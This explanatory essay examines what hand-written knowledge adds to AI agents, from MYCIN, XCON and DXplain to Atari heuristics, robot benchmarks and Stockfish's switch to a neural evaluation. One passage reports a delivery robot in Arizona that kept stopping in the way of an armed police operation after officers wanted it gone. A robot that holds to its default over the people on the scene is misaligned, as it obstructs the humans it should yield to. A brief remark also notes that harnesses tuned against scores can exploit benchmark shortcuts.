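# What hand-specified knowledge and actions add to an agent's performance and robustness

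## What it means to build knowledge and actions into an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action. Developers can write a policy by hand or have a program learn one from data or from trial and error. Many working systems contain both learned and hand-written parts, and a system is a hybrid when both kinds of parts share the decision. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much the hand-written part is worth.

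Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual notation. At step t the agent executes an action A_t and receives an observation O_{t+1} and a reward R_{t+1}, a number that scores the outcome. The policy π(A_t | H_t) assigns a probability to each possible action, given the history H_t of observations so far. This definition doesn't depend on where the policy came from, so a hand-written rule is also a policy, one that puts all its probability on one action.

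The textbook section *Prototypical Applications* uses the example of a delivery robot that carries parcels and drinks from room to room in an office building. Some rooms need keys, the robot can push doors but not pull them, and a stairway could damage it. It observes its surroundings with cameras, sonar and laser range finders, and sends commands to its wheels and grippers. Its designer also gives it knowledge of what it can do, which objects it may meet and what a request means, and perhaps a map. An agent's domain knowledge is the facts, rules and procedures about one field that it has in advance.

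### Where the knowledge goes

Developers can put that knowledge in several different places, and the place matters.

One place developers can build in knowledge is the description of the situation that the policy receives. They may convert a camera image from a large grid of numbers into a position on the map, a list of nearby people and a flag for "door open". This makes the decision much easier, but the policy cannot respond to anything the description leaves out. Video-game agents also use hand-designed descriptions, though to a lesser degree. Hessel and colleagues describe how most agents for the old Atari games shrink each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 grey one and stack four frames together, because people worked out that this suits Atari.

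A developer can also specify the action set, which is all the actions the agent may choose from. The smallest actions the environment accepts, such as a single motor command, are called primitive actions. A developer can replace these with larger units like "go to room 214" or "wait for the lift". If the unit is a fixed sequence of primitive actions, it is a macro-action; if it has its own internal policy and stopping rule, reinforcement learning researchers call it an option. Larger actions leave the agent far fewer sequences to search. With four motor commands and a hundred steps per trip, there are 4^100 possible trips, or about 10^60. With five larger actions and six choices per trip, there are 5^6, or 15,625. A learner can try a good fraction of the 15,625 but essentially none of the 10^60. However, it can't learn to back out of the lift if the developer left that action out.

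Decision rules are the most familiar form of built-in knowledge: if a person is within one metre, stop. So is the scoring of outcomes, though people notice it less. A developer who rewards fast deliveries and penalises collisions has written down a view of the job. Even the arithmetic carries assumptions. Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum of future rewards,

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

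where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward that arrives after a further hundred steps keeps about 37 percent of its weight. At γ = 0.9 it keeps less than a hundredth of one percent, so the robot would learn almost nothing from a collision that far downstream. Atari researchers commonly go further and clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Where all the rewards are larger than one, the agent then learns to score often, whatever each score is worth.

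Developers can also write knowledge in plain English for an agent built on a language model. A skill is a written package of procedural instructions that the model can load for a task. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a search or a file edit, so its tools are part of its action set. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Bad Genius* (2026) treats the evaluated agent as the model and its harness together, so a benchmark score measures the performance of both combined.

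### Expected and unexpected conditions

Suppose the developers have built some of this in. Did it raise performance on the deliveries they had planned for? And what happens when the robot meets something they had not planned for? The second question concerns robustness: how well performance holds when conditions differ from those for which people designed, tuned or trained the agent. (Usage varies. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, keeps "robustness" for anticipated variation and calls the handling of unforeseen situations "flexibility".)

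Real delivery robots show why the two need separate answers. In March 2026, robots from two companies smashed through glass bus shelters in Chicago within 48 hours. One of the companies, Coco Robotics, told Popular Science in *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* that this was its first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries. Neither company had explained the cause. Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona* reports that a robot making a delivery in Arizona came upon an armed police operation and stopped. Officers wanted it to leave, but it stayed, and they had to change their plan for entering the house. The owners said the robot had behaved as intended by stopping and waiting safely. That is probably true, and stopping is a sensible default in nearly any other situation.

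An armed police operation on the delivery route is a long-tail situation, one of a great many that are each rare. Any single one barely affects an agent's average score, so the average gives little evidence of how the agent would handle it. Two policies that act identically in every tested situation will get identical scores, however much they differ in untested ones.

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Developers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks. The benchmark paper *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that modest changes cut success from 95 percent to below 30 percent, and that changes to the camera angle and the robot's starting position lowered it most. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images,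 delayed commands and stray sentences in the instruction, at three strengths each, for a total of 13,200 disturbed runs per model. Success was 79 to 97 percent on the clean tasks and 40 to 63 percent on the disturbed ones.

Two of the seven models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, scored exactly 95 percent under clean conditions, but 57.4 and 49.7 percent when disturbed. Part of the difference comes from AVA-VLA's unusual sensitivity to distracting sentences in the instruction, which its clean score didn't show. With even the mildest distracting sentence, AVA-VLA kept 1.6 percent of its clean success, while five of the other models kept roughly 60 to 73 percent of theirs.

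Still, the models with the best and worst clean scores in this experiment also scored best and worst under disturbance, and only one of the seven changed rank noticeably. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a similar result in image classification. In 2019, researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous benchmarks from scratch. Accuracy dropped, but models that had improved on the old test had mostly improved on the new one too. So an ordinary score can be a fair guide to which system is better, even when it poorly predicts how well that system will do under new conditions. The size of the drop also varies between models. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a more recent model at 96.75 percent on standard LIBERO and 80.03 percent across the 10,030 variants of the *LIBERO-Plus* set.

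A system can be robust to one kind of disturbance and not to another. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 88.1 percent under sensor noise, the best of all the models compared, but only 9.8 percent when the camera moved. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which disturbs only the robot's hardware and setup, found that training on visual disturbances gave no protection against faults that leave the images unchanged. These are all learned policies, so trouble outside the expected conditions is not limited to hand-written rules, which have a reputation for brittleness.

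### Sutton and Brooks

Two short essays from March 2019 state the general positions. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, draws on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, "by a large margin". Sutton argues that when researchers build knowledge into their agents, it always helps in the short term, but later it stops helping and even gets in the way. Breakthroughs then come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning. Chess is the main example, followed by Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech competition sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, for instance, statistical models beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

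Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it improves without new ideas, while a hand-written rule stays as good as it was when written. Researchers' time is also limited, and writing rules takes time away from work on scalable methods. Sutton concedes that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance.

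The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), where he argues that human design is still present but has moved to other parts of the work. Networks that label images owe much of their success to convolution, a structure people chose so that the network treats an object as the same wherever it appears in the frame. People also pick the architecture, set up the training and label the data, and Brooks regards encoding knowledge in labels as "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly. He also argues that a fair comparison has to count everything a solution uses, including human ingenuity and electricity, and notes that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain needs 20.

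The two disagree less about the facts than about how much importance to give them. Sutton also mentions convolution, as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still use. He treats it as a small remainder, while the reply credits it with making the system work. This makes the reply hard to refute in its broadest form, since one can always find some human choice in a system. Sutton's essay is easier to test, because one good counterexample would refute its bold claim that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term."

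Sutton and Brooks say little about unforeseen situations. Sutton calls the world's complexity endless, which suggests that no designer could list all of it. Brooks cites a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and blames its lack of built-in colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different light. In his view, building in the right human knowledge protects a system from surprises.

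Researchers now have the same dispute about language-model agents. *SimpleEvol* (2026) invokes the bitter lesson to argue for plainer frameworks with less human-designed structure. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) had agents design models for monitoring the health of machinery, and found that toolkits and skills written by people added nothing on average. Yet the models the agents produced were specialised, and the paper draws the opposite lesson about them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between specialising a system and building expert knowledge into it. Developers of a protein-folding system may need to know less and less about proteins, while the system still gains from working only on proteins.

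### What a fair comparison needs

Most of the examples in the two essays compare whole research programmes, which differ in many ways. To find out what a hand-built part contributes, an experimenter has to run the same learner with and without it. This kind of experiment is called an ablation.

Hessel and colleagues tested the standard Atari heuristics by training one learning algorithm on 57 games, with eight random seeds each, and swapping one component at a time between a hand-set version and a version that adapts during training. Learning how long to repeat each action worked almost as well as the hand-tuned rule of always repeating it four times. A learned discount factor did slightly better than the tuned one, and learning from the raw screen beat the hand-made image processing. Hand-set reward clipping did clearly better than its adaptive replacement.

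The experimenters then moved two complete agents, one with all the heuristics and one with all the adaptive parts, to 28 simulated physical control tasks without changing any settings. The adaptive agent did much better on average. Both agents trained from scratch on the new tasks, so this comparison measures whether a design carries over to a new field, not whether a trained policy copes with a surprise in the middle of a delivery.

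Matched pairs can also mislead when the agent ignores the addition. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) reports 36 comparisons between agents that differed only in whether they had a prepared set of human papers and code. The references improved the result in 20 cases, worsened it in 15 and made no difference in one, which is close to chance. But the agents opened only 5.4 percent of the material, so this is decent evidence that providing references does little, and much weaker evidence that the knowledge in them was useless.

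A fair comparison also requires matching the tuning effort. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn that popular learning algorithms are sensitive to their many adjustable settings and to details of implementation. If a team spends months tuning its own system and runs the rival on default settings, the comparison mostly measures the difference in tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for tuning the baseline with at least as much care and computation as the new method and stating the budget, and notes that many apparent gains shrink or vanish when this is done. Effort is harder to match for hand-written systems because budgets rarely include the expert's hours. Chollet makes the general point that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough prior knowledge or enough training data, and the score alone does not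 show which they used.

A test of robustness must use situations that are new to the agent's designers as well as to the agent. A hand-written program has no training data, so every input is trivially new to it, but its author may have studied the test for weeks. Chollet therefore defines developer-aware generalization as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before.

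*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) describes how the web agent STeP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, using policies its developers had written for those specific tasks. It scored 35.8 percent, more than double the best of the benchmark's original baselines. One policy reaches a user's profile on the Reddit copy by appending a fixed suffix to the web address, which works until the site changes its address format. Even small risks like this compound over a long task. If each hand-written step has a 2 percent chance of failing and a task needs thirty of them, the task succeeds about 55 percent of the time (0.98^30). The paper predicts that accuracy would fall drastically on unfamiliar websites, but it did not test this and could not have done so on WebArena, which has no held-out tasks. Hand-written policies were still a sensible choice for STeP's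 developers, who were aiming at tasks known in advance.

*AI Agents That Matter* recommends holding back more as the claim gets broader: new samples for a claim about one fixed task, changed conditions if the agent should handle change, whole tasks for a claim about a domain, and whole domains for a claim of full generality. Of the 17 agent benchmarks it examined, five had a suitable held-out set or a stated plan for one. Even new tasks may not be enough. *Bad Genius* points out that a benchmark's protocol can contain shortcuts that stay the same when the tasks change. If developers or an automated optimiser have revised a harness against the scores, it can exploit those shortcuts even on unseen tasks.

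## Expert systems in medicine and computer configuration

An expert system is a program that applies knowledge its developers have collected from human specialists, usually in the form of if-then rules. The developers specify nearly everything in the program by hand, including the vocabulary for describing a case, the decision rules and the list of possible recommendations. Two of the best known expert systems are MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics, and XCON, which worked out how to assemble computers. Both date from the 1970s and 1980s. Developers now encode expertise in a later form, as written skills for language models.

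### How a MYCIN rule works

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to help physicians treat bacterial infections of the blood, and later extended it to meningitis. The original program had 200 rules (Shortliffe, 1976, *Details of the Consultation System*), and by 1978 it had almost 500. MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify a bacterium, it looked up the rules with conclusions about its identity and checked their conditions against the facts on record. If a fact was missing, the program could ask the physician.

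Suppose a laboratory grows a bacterium from a patient's blood sample. Under one of MYCIN's rules, if the bacterium stains gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), is rod-shaped, and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The expert who supplied the rule also supplied the 0.8, which is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (disproved) and +1 (certain).

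The laboratory findings have certainty factors too. In Shortliffe's worked example the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape less so (0.8) and the growth in oxygen less again (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of these as its belief in the whole premise, then multiplies that by the strength of the rule:

min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

So MYCIN records "Enterobacteriaceae" with a certainty of 0.48, and other rules can add to that figure. If the certainty of any condition had been 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have treated the premise as false and drawn no conclusion from the rule. Shortliffe chose the 0.2 threshold by experiment.

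Other rules match the bacterium to a drug. For a *Bacteroides* infection, they list five drugs, each with a number, from 0.99 for clindamycin down to 0.27 for carbenicillin. Another rule removes clindamycin, vancomycin and three other drugs from the candidates whenever the patient has meningitis. In effect, the developers used that rule to shrink the action set by hand for meningitis cases.

### The blinded test of 1979

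An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN received a written summary of each case, and nobody modified the program for the test. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student worked from the same summaries and could use any reference book.

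Each case had ten prescriptions, including the treatment the hospital had actually given. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

The judges found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 percent, and the best of them reached 62.5. The hospital's actual treatment scored 57.5 percent, the resident 45 and the student 30. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, which only three of the five faculty members did. The hospital's doctors covered every one too, but they did so by prescribing broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough.

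MYCIN led the best specialist by 2 ratings out of 80. The study's statistical test rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, which isn't surprising with the student at 30 percent, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. A fair reading is that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, which is still impressive for a program of a few hundred rules.

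The generally low scores also reflect disagreement among the judges. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases. In each, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many judges wanted two drugs. In one of these, four of the eight judges had themselves prescribed penicillin alone.

Yu and colleagues credit the result to the amount of detail in the rules and to the program's thoroughness. MYCIN checked the risk factors for each kind of meningitis every time, whereas a physician may not think of a rare disease. Its developers also kept it current. For one patient, the rules already included a suitable drug combination that had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals.

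So the hand-written knowledge raised performance on the task it was written for. The ten patients were new to the people who wrote it, but all ten had meningitis, so the test was a weak measure of performance in unforeseen situations.

### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, let customers configure their own VAX machines from about 400 supported components. Nearly every order was therefore unique, and some lacked a necessary part. DEC tried and failed several times to automate order checking with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program, R1, which DEC later renamed XCON. It added any missing parts to each order and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so parts should go.

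The prototype needed only about 250 rules to configure simple orders, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), but special situations took another 500. Experts couldn't list those extra rules in advance. They noticed a gap only when they saw the program make a mistake, and each conversation about a mistake produced several new rules. McDermott coded two subtasks as fixed procedures because the experts swore they had already told him everything about them, but they had left things out.

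In late 1979 six experts checked the program's output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and ten involved finer detail than human configurers normally worked out. People at DEC expected the program to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon. But from May to December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders.

That figure overstates the program's errors. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes, and two of these, wrong data in the order and confusion by the person reporting, were not the program's fault. If the split was exactly even, the rules or the component database caused errors in about 24 percent of orders. That is close to the earlier rate of 12 mistakes in 50, even though McDermott and DEC had repaired all 12, partly because orders had become more complex. McDermott's explanation is that the program had been run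 on "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders". This is another example of the long tail, and fixing the errors from 50 orders had done little to reduce it.

The program coped better with new demands from its users. It added missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of all orders, but the factory's staff preferred to ask the customer first. Developers fixed this with about 50 new rules, which took less than one person-month. They then added roughly 100 rules for customers with special requirements and 100 more for floor layouts, with few changes to the existing rules. Developers can adapt a rule-based program to situations nobody planned for, provided someone is available to write the rules.

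DEC needed more and more of that work. Polit, a DEC employee, continues McDermott's count in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), as do Soloway, Bachant and Jensen in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Version for DEC's formal test |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a complete rewrite |
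| December 1980 | about 850 | New capabilities and corrections |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | In routine use for VAX-11 orders |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100 rules, or about twelve every working day. Soloway and colleagues, who studied XCON with DEC engineers, describe its performance as satisfactory but the program as increasingly difficult to change. Much of the change came from outside the program. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge in XCON changed each year, and ranks upkeep as the most serious drawback of the rule-based approach.

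McDermott had seen an early version of the difficulty in 1980. Rules added one at a time become tangled and redundant, and his team's rewrite cut the number of rules by a third. He expected at least one more rewrite. By 1987 DEC was writing a successor to XCON in RIME, a new rule language it had designed to make maintenance easier.

Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of any expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train more people for this kind of work.

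XCON may well have been worth its cost. Lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, report that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and saved about $25 million a year. The notes give no source for these numbers, so they are best treated as rough. Still, DEC kept paying for the upkeep for years, which suggests that its managers thought the program was useful.

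Sutton complains that hand-written rules don't improve. XCON's rules became less accurate as DEC's products changed. A learned configurer would also have needed new training data to keep up with those changes. The two approaches differ in who does the updating, which at DEC was the job of specially trained staff.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called nearly all expert systems "brittle". He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and that they usually don't recognise their own limits. XCON fits the first description only loosely, since DEC did extend it, though not easily. McCarthy's example of the second is MYCIN.

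If a user enters that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through diarrhoea and fluid loss, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. The advice is sound by MYCIN's rules, which match a bacterium with a drug that works against it but do not account for whether the patient survives in the meantime. McCarthy points out that MYCIN can represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death.

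MYCIN handled unknown terms more safely. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and when a user typed in a bacterium missing from its vocabulary, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but a doctor could see that the program had reached its limit. The cholera case is more dangerous because every word of the input is in the program's vocabulary, so the output looks like any other recommendation.

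McCarthy concedes that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. He considers MYCIN reasonably good without common sense as long as its user has some. Some of the experts he consulted would have let doctors buy the program if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it didn't recognise its limits. MYCIN never went into routine use. The cholera case is a single example that McCarthy chose to make a point, and MYCIN was meant for blood infections and meningitis, not cholera. The example shows that this kind of failure can happen, but there is no count of how often doctors would have run into it.

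McCarthy wanted to fix this by giving programs common sense in a form they could use, but he admitted that researchers only partly understood it. Douglas Lenat began the largest attempt, Cyc, in the same year, 1984. People would write down everyday knowledge in formal logic (that a dead patient can't recover, for instance) so that specialised programs could use it when their own rules didn't cover a case. Such facts go out of date more slowly than DEC's product catalogue. Lenat's team entered millions of them over the following decades, and Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became the common foundation that would have made other expert systems less brittle. The programs that eventually had broad everyday knowledge were language models, which learned it from text.

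### DXplain against language models

DXplain, a medical expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital has had since 1984, is still in use. A user enters a patient's findings, and the program returns a list of diseases that could explain them. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*. They report that DXplain's knowledge base has grown to more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings.

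The study used 36 real, difficult cases that had not been published, which matters because a language model may have seen published cases in training. Each system listed up to 25 possible diagnoses per case, and the systems were compared on whether their lists included the correct one. UCSF CODEX, a centre for research on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, describes the study as the first direct comparison between a traditional diagnostic program and the newer language models.

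*Traditional AI better at diagnosis*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72 percent of 36 cases when laboratory results were included, compared with 64 percent for ChatGPT and 58 percent for Gemini. Without laboratory results, the figures were 56, 42 and 39 percent. DXplain therefore led ChatGPT by three cases with the results (26 to 23) and by five without them (20 to 15). The three-case lead could easily be luck, and the five-case lead is only somewhat more convincing. The researchers work at the laboratory that develops DXplain. Despite its title, Mass General Brigham's announcement, *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI*, describes DXplain as only "somewhat better".

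The result is remarkable for a four-decade-old program, but it is already dated. The study used DXplain as it stood between January and May 2024, so the language models in the comparison were probably from about that time, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A later study from the same hospital group tested 21 language models during 2025 on 29 standardised cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider along the way, which is what DXplain produces. But the two studies used different cases and scoring, so these results can't show whether a current model would outperform DXplain.

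The DXplain researchers would rather combine expert systems with language models. Before an expert system can use a patient's story, someone has to translate it into the terms of the knowledge base, and language models are good at reading such stories. In preliminary work that Mass General Brigham describes, a language model extracts clinical findings from a doctor's written notes, which the expert system could then use.

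## Chess engines and the end of hand-written evaluation

DXplain's developers still maintain a knowledge base that dates from 1984, but the developers of Stockfish deleted most of their hand-written chess knowledge in 2023. Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, and is one of the strongest in the world. Engines can play each other tens of thousands of times, so developers can measure how a single piece of knowledge affects an engine's play far more precisely than anyone could measure such effects with MYCIN's ten patients.

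### How an engine scores a position

A chess engine combines search and evaluation. The search tries moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops some moves ahead, and the evaluation function gives each position there a number, positive if White is better. The engine then works backward from these numbers to the current position, assuming that both players always choose their best move.

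Suppose move A leaves White at +0.5 against Black's best reply. If the engine finds one reply to move B that leaves White at −3, it can skip all the other replies to B, because A is already better for White. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a lot of work without changing the result.

Stockfish's evaluation was hand-written until 2020. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it worked. The program computes a list of features φ of the position s, multiplies each by a weight w, and adds them up:

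v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Take a position where White is one pawn ahead, but two of the pawns that should shelter White's king are gone. Black has two isolated pawns, which have no neighbouring pawns to defend them. With illustrative weights of 1.00 for material, 0.40 for king safety and 0.15 for pawn structure, the score is

(1.00 × 1) − (0.40 × 2) + (0.15 × 2) = +0.50

so White is ahead by half a pawn. The real function had many more terms, for things like trapped pieces and pairs of bishops, and its developers tuned the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic methods. The sum means little halfway through an exchange of pieces, so the engine plays out any pending captures before it applies the formula.

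### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It examined 200 million positions per second on average, and Sutton's essay treats its victory as a triumph of search. But its designers also built a lot of chess knowledge into it. Their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, set out a plan to include every evaluation term found in chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players. The designers also left room to attach extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

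Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that IBM then hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to improve the program's evaluation function, and argues that raw speed cannot make up for a weak one. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) credits Deep Blue's later victory to several factors, including the chips, the parallel search and the complex evaluation function. Nobody replayed the match without Benjamin's additions, so we cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

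### AlphaZero and the argument over its match

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had no hand-written evaluation at all. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability for each move (p) and a prediction of the game's result (v). The program uses both to guide its search, which spends most of its effort on moves that look promising. It starts with random network settings, plays against itself, and after each game adjusts the network to reduce

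(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's actual result (−1, 0 or +1), so the first term penalises wrong predictions. π records how often the search chose each move, so the second term trains the network to propose the moves the search chose most often. The last term keeps the network's settings θ from growing too large.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. Silver and colleagues report that in a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The same algorithm beat the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong.

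Chess players and programmers objected to the match conditions. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, who did not consider the match a meaningful comparison. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for spending more time on some moves than others. The Stockfish version was a year old, and it ran with too little memory and an untested number of search threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also reasonably called the "4 hours" of training misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games, and four hours on 5,000 processors is more than two years on one.

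DeepMind ran a larger test the next year. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. They ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a book of prepared openings. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, adds that AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and lost only when given a thirtieth.

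Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 percent of games in the first match to 84 percent in the second. AlphaZero's lead also shrank. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who leads by d points is expected to take a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available score. AlphaZero's 64 percent in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo, and its 57.45 percent in the second to about 52. The original conditions therefore probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but it was still the stronger program.

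The hardware objection is harder to settle because the two programs ran on different kinds of processor. They also searched differently, so even a fair match couldn't have shown how much of the lead came from replacing the hand-written evaluation.

### Stockfish replaces its own evaluation

Stockfish's developers came much closer to a clean comparison in August 2020, when they added a small neural network to the engine and kept its search. The network does the same job as the old formula, so they could play the two versions against each other. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo over 60,000 games on one processor thread and 89.5 over 40,000 games on eight, each with a margin of error of about 2. A 90-point lead means scoring about 63 percent of the available points.

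Earlier attempts to put neural networks into this kind of search had failed because the networks were too slow. Yu Nasu solved the problem for shogi in 2018 with a design called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates part of the calculation and reuses the rest. The network was still about half as fast as the hand-written formula, according to *Chess AI* (2021), but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the lost speed.

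The developers also used the hand-written evaluation to train its replacement. They had Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth with the old formula, then trained the network to predict the resulting scores. The network could therefore estimate immediately what the old formula needed to search several moves ahead to find. This is a good example of Brooks's argument that people also build in knowledge through training labels.

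At first the hand-written formula remained useful. On the day the network arrived, the developers restricted the network to positions where material was fairly even and used the faster formula for lopsided ones. A TalkChess forum post, *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)*, reproduces the note on this change, which gained about 18 Elo in a short test. The first official release with the network, Stockfish 12, was roughly 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), though that figure covers everything new in the release.

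Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation formula in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) logs a follow-up clean-up on 13 July. The formula made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and by then the engine used it only in positions that were nearly decided. In three tests of 100,000 games each, listed in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, removing it weakened the engine by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo, or between a quarter and a third of a point per hundred games. The developers decided the formula wasn't worth maintaining. The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in early 2024.

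*SF wiki exploration*, a copy of the project's documentation, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network, compared with about 90 in 2020. The gap grew partly because the developers stopped improving the hand-written evaluation once they had the network. They had hoped it might still supply ideas for the network or the search, but it didn't.

### What people still write

The latest version, Stockfish 19, is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, and its developers report that it regularly wins engine championships. They trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Training scores previously came from the hand-written formula.

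People still choose the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The people who wrote the old formula would have recognized both ideas, but training now determines how much a threat or a pair of pawns is worth.

| Part of the program | Stockfish before 2020 | AlphaZero | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written |
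| Description of the position | Hand-chosen chess features | Piece positions and basic rule information | Hand-chosen inputs, including pawn pairs |
| Evaluation | Hand-written terms, tuned weights | Learned | Learned |
| Search | Alpha-beta with hand-written shortcuts | General search, guided by learned move probabilities | Alpha-beta with hand-written shortcuts |

Some of the search shortcuts contain chess knowledge. In null-move pruning, the engine checks what happens if a player skips a turn. If the player is still doing very well, the engine cuts the search short, on the assumption that an actual move would be even better. This assumption is nearly always right, but it fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. The programmers knew about zugzwang, so they added simple checks that switch the shortcut off where it seems likely.

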